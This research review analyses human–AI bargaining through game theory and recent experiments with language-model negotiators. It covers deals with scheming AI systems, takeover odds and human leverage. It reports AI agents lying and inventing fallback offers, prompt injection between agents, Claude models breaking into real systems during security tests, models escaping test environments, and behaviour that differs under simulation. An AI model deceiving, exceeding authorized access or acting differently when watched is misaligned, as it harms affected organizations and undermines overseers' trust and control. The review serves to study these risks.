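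What a system would accept also depends on how much it values additional resources. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* considered the case for deals extremely strong because some schemers might value each additional resource less than the last. If a system scored control of 1% of all resources at 95 and control of everything at 100, it would prefer a guaranteed 1% to a 90% chance of taking over. The commenter also suggested offering the system something for a confession and more for convincing evidence, since sceptics would not believe a confession alone.

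Neither side has an obvious reason to trust the other. Developers regularly put AI systems in fictional situations to see how they behave, so a system has good reason to treat a generous offer as another test. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AI systems into revealing their misalignment. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed formal honesty policies, under which developers would attach a credible marker of honesty to genuine offers and compensate systems they had deceived in safety tests. Developers would then be unable to use some of their training and testing methods. It might also help if an independent foundation held the payment, because the system would then rely more on the foundation than on the developer.

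Timing makes this worse, because the system gives up what the developer wants when it confesses. The developer then has the evidence and can retrain the system or keep it out of use, so the system has almost nothing left to bargain with. A payment the developer can cancel after the confession is therefore worth very little. Salib made a related point to Transformer, that a system which reveals itself may lose its part in a cooperative future.

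The developer, in turn, can safely pay only for things it can check, such as evidence of tampering, but not a promise never to seek power. It is also unclear who is making the promise, since a deal made in one conversation may not bind other copies of the same model. A badly designed reward could even encourage scheming. If each piece of evidence of past misconduct earned $5,000, a system might misbehave to produce evidence it could sell.

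There is little evidence that paying AI systems works. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, offered Claude 3 Opus a deal that let it object to a task, with up to $4,000 going to causes of its choice. It accepted more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection to Fish.

### When one side would almost certainly win

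Humans could offer early schemers little because those systems would probably lose a fight. When the odds are reversed, Fearon's range leaves little for humans. Suppose an AI system would win a war against humans with a probability of 0.95, and the losses from fighting would equal 0.02 of everything there is for the AI system and 0.03 for humans. Any settlement that both sides prefer to war then gives humans between 0.05 − 0.03 and 0.05 + 0.02, or 2% to 7% of the total, and Nash's solution gives them 4.5%.

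Suppose humans now hold 90%, which doesn't change this range. On the boundary reading, they keep the 90% if talks fail, and the two sides negotiate only over the gains from trade. On the conflict reading, humans can't count on keeping the 90% if talks fail, because the AI system could expect to take most of it.

Even a 4.5% share of resources might not be a bad result for humans if AI made everything much more productive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares what humans would get in a peaceful bargain with what they had before AI existed. In its main example, humans are as well off as before if the share of resources they keep, multiplied by the factor by which AI has raised its productivity, equals 1. With a 20-fold rise, they need 5%, so they would be better off at 7% and slightly worse off at 4.5%. At 2%, they would need a 50-fold rise.

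Mohseni argues more broadly that bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if it failed, which can be less than they would have had if the two sides had never met. A deal can therefore be peaceful and efficient and still leave people worse off than before. The boundary-based default is in effect a proposal to make failed bargaining leave people with what they would have had if the two sides had never met.

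In Mohseni's model, if an AI doesn't care about humans, they need leverage, which they have if the AI depends on what they supply or if they can make a conflict damaging for it. Suppose sustaining human workers and institutions takes 10% of all resources. A self-interested AI will support them as long as it could produce less than 90% as much without them. The arrangement ends when the AI becomes independent of humans, and greater ability alone doesn't end it. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that more capable systems will become more independent, and allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing.

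A self-interested neighbour will respect a boundary if it would lose more than it gained by crossing it. In the example, the AI system holds 10% and has a 95% chance of getting everything, so for the boundary to hold, war and lost trade would have to take away more than 85% of everything. If the AI system valued the boundary for its own sake, a smaller loss would be enough. Carlsmith likewise names hard power and ethics as the two things that make agents respect a boundary in the standard story of an AI takeover, in which the AI systems end up with all the power and no ethics.

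The threat of punishment also has to be believable. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI system that wants zinc and can either buy it from humans or steal it. The system expects humans to punish a theft only if punishment would harm them less than the theft itself, so it buys the zinc in that case and steals it otherwise. A long series of small thefts could therefore succeed where one large theft would fail, unless humans were as stubborn as Friedman's homeowner.

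### Trade that weakens the fallback

The town can also weaken its own fallback, for example by scrapping its generators and buying the plant's cheaper electricity. Suppose its no-deal payoff has fallen from 30 to 10 when the agreement at (65, 55) comes up for renewal. Nash's solution now gives (55, 65), so the town loses 10 points to the AI system. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives (64, 56), a loss of 3.7 points for the town.

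This complicates Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade keeps the peace by making the two sides depend on each other. In their model, mutual dependence does make war unattractive, but under Nash's solution the division of the gains depends on the difference between the two sides' no-deal payoffs. If dependence on trade lowered each side's no-deal payoff by 20 points, to (10, 0), the agreement would stay at (65, 55), although a breakdown would be much worse for both. If only the town became dependent, peace might be just as secure, but the town would get worse terms, and they would be worse still if the AI system also came to need the town less.

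The fallback can also shrink without any agreement. Mohseni notes that humans could lose land, energy and materials to AI systems through competition, as the town would if the AI system bought up its fuel.

Under Nash's solution, the town should be willing to pay up to 10 points per contract to keep its generators working, even if it never switches them on. This is hard to justify to taxpayers because scrapping the generators would lower the next electricity bill, while the loss would appear only when the contract is renewed. Rebuilding the generators at that point may take longer than the talks.

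## From 2025: how AI agents treat no-deal payoffs and other parties' boundaries

The AI system in the plant example bargains as the theories assume. It knows what it would get without a deal, and its demands depend on that payoff. Researchers can now check whether real AI agents behave this way, because companies have begun to let language models haggle over prices and contracts. Strong models nearly always turn down deals that are worse than no deal. Few experiments have varied the no-deal payoff, so there is much less evidence on whether it affects the agreements these models reach.

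### Turning down bad deals

A buyer who will pay at most $90 and a seller who needs at least $100 should part without a deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models in this kind of position 600 times each. The simulated opponent never agreed to a price beyond its own limit, so a deal could happen only if the model broke its limit. That happened once in 7,800 such negotiations. Across all the negotiations, including those where a deal was possible, seven models never broke a serious rule, and the worst did so in about 2% of cases.

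Weaker models more often agree to deals that lose money or exceed their budget. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had nine models bargain with each other over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave nine older models a budget or a wholesale cost and had them trade real products such as cars and electronics. The smallest model overspent its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 3.0% and 0.3%.

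Some results look better because the researchers had already removed the worst models. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that 13 models respected their no-deal payoffs in 95% to 100% of deals. But the researchers had selected those 13 from 326 candidates, partly by testing whether models would reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed.

An agent also has to know what its owner would lose. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without anyone approving them beforehand. If two agents couldn't agree, each person kept their own things and money, which is the boundary-based default in its simplest form. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The purchase broke no rule, but he would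 probably have been better off without it. The agents knew their owners only from interviews of less than ten minutes. A town that sent an agent to negotiate with the power plant would have a similar problem, because the agent could defend the town's 30 points only if it knew what they consisted of.

Agents rarely fail to agree when a deal is possible. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, while a fifth of the Aberdeen students who bargained freely over £10 did not. Frequent agreement makes threats more profitable, because the AI system seldom bears the loss from carrying them out. Threatening a power cut gains the AI system 9 points on average if one negotiation in five fails, and 12.3 points if only one in a hundred fails.

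### Changing the no-deal payoff

Under Nash's solution, a party gets 50 cents more for each extra dollar it would have without a deal, but the people in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments got only 20 to 30 cents more.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that directly varied AI agents' alternatives to a deal. It used a house sale in which the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models then played both sides in six scenarios, in which one or both sides had either a strong alternative and little time pressure or a weak alternative and a lot of time pressure.

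A seller in a strong position should get a higher price than one in a weak position. Four models, each tested with and without details about the house, give eight comparisons. In seven, the median price was the same for both sellers. In the eighth, it rose from $226,300 to $235,000 when the seller became weaker. When the buyer's position changed instead, the price moved in the expected direction twice, moved in the opposite direction twice and did not change four times. Under the outside-option principle, a better alternative need not affect the price if nobody would take it. But the weaker side was also in more of a hurry, which should have worsened its price. Because the alternative and the urgency changed together, the experiment can't be used to estimate how much the price moves for each dollar of improvement in a side's alternative, which Nash's solution puts at half a dollar.

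These models were small even in 2025, and stronger ones behave very differently. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a bargaining game. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit for one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, its no-deal payoff is a loss of $8,000, so accepting any price above zero is better than no deal. The buyer can make one final offer.

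When buyers learned that the seller had adapted the unit, they offered at most $1,000 for it. The sellers foresaw this and never adapted. An equal split of the gains wouldn't have persuaded them to adapt either, because adapting would have raised the price from $5,000 to $11,000, and the extra $6,000 wouldn't have covered the cost.

A contract can protect the seller. Yao and colleagues compared several kinds of contract with the results of Hoppe and Schmitz's 2011 laboratory experiment, in which people played a game with the same structure. The table shows how often the seller adapted the unit.

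| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None; the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| A fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at 15; otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer may buy at 15 or let the option lapse and offer less | 67.2% | 0% |

The price of 15 was €15 for the people and $15,000 for the agents. The last row matters most for boundaries. A buyer under that contract can always ignore the agreed price, so in theory the contract protects nobody. Yet it made people considerably more willing to invest, which Hoppe and Schmitz thought was because it gave both sides an idea of what they were entitled to. The contract had no such effect on the agents' willingness to invest. Nor did a variant with no contract whose instructions mentioned $15,000 as a commonly quoted price, although people might use such a number as a focal point.

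To check whether the agents were repeating a textbook answer, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting would waste money even under the contract that had always worked. In the 48 games that tested this most directly, no seller adapted. The results were the same when the agents weren't told to maximize profit, so the instruction wasn't the cause.

The game does not test Nash's half, because a buyer who makes a final offer can take the whole surplus. It does suggest that strong agents notice exactly how bad the other side's fallback is and bargain accordingly. If the AI system in the plant example behaved like these buyers, a convention it could break without consequences would not protect the town. But each game was played once, so the agents had no reputation to lose, and reputation is one of the main things that might make a convention work.

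Other features of the agents may matter as much as the no-deal payoff. When two copies of the same model bargained in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's, although all of them had the same instructions. A difference of 30 percentage points would be worth 21 points of the surplus between the town and the AI system, more than the 12.5 that the AI system gains by threatening a blackout. The patience that the instructions assigned to each side mattered even more and accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental design explained. An owner can therefore influence the split by telling an agent to bargain as if delay mattered less to the owner than it really does.

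Agents also respond to things that should not affect them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what the other side valued but seldom used that knowledge to get better terms, and that opening offers largely determined the final agreement. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, buyers with the largest budgets got discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest, because they tended to accept any price they could afford. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o gained about as much as people did, but the agents made concessions that the other side was likely to accept, while people cared more about fairness.

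### Bluffs, tricks and missing threats

A party can change the apparent no-deal outcome by lying about it. If the town believed that the AI system's fallback was 40 when it was really 20, Nash's solution would move from (65, 55) to (55, 65). Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an alternative in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

In *PieArena*, lying of all kinds was more common. AI judges, checked against human ratings, put the rate at about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying was often more frequent when only a price was at stake, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in negotiations over price alone. Agents that lied more than their opponents took slightly larger shares, by roughly 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lying, but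 this correlation doesn't prove that the lies worked.

Some of the pressure comes from the people who instruct the agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but on worse terms, while dominant agents got better terms. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that prompt injection could be effective. This means slipping text into a message to make the other side's agent do something its owner doesn't want. In Critch's terms, it goes further than the buyer who reads a seller's face, because it interferes with how the other party decides.

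In all of these experiments, the worst either side can do if talks fail is walk away, as in Nash's 1950 paper. The experiments therefore can't show whether an AI agent would threaten a blackout or give in to such a threat, and Nash's 1953 theory remains untested on these agents.

### Entering without permission

Outside these games, some AI systems have entered computer systems without permission. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during security tests. The instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. The models tended to explain away signs that the systems were real and continue with the task. One decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet and stopped when it realized its mistake, although it usually continued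 when researchers re-ran the episode. Another knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that this was allowed. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorization after testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

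These incidents are evidence against the boundary-based default as a prediction, but they have no bearing on whether it would be fair. They also show how a boundary can fail without anybody rejecting the norm behind it. The model that assumed it had permission attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, so marking a boundary clearly can help. But Claude Mythos 5 kept going when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. A party to a dispute usually has some excuse for thinking that a boundary doesn't apply. In a separate business exercise, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. Critch described this gap between recognizing a norm and following it.

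In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. If the AI system had an 80% chance of cutting the town's power after failed talks, Nash's solution would give the town 55 points. The town would get about 61 points if the chance were 30%, and 65 if the power were sure to stay on.

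These results don't show how likely the models are to behave this way outside the exercise. Their task was to attack something, and the exercise had no permitted solution. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that recognizes a simulation might behave badly there but well when the harm is real, or it might behave well only for the test. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that misbehaviour this serious was possible.

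Higher stakes would change the agents' incentives as well as the size of the payoffs. In the bargaining experiments, the agents pursued assigned goals, usually for imaginary money, and could gain nothing by taking what the other side had. An AI system with its own goals and control of a power plant would have something to gain, and experiments on selling chairs can't measure how strongly it would be tempted. Results from weaker systems can also mislead. Results from the small models of 2025 suggested that AI agents pay little attention to who has the better fallback, but within a year Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were offering $1,000 for something worth $22,000 because the seller had nowhere else to go.
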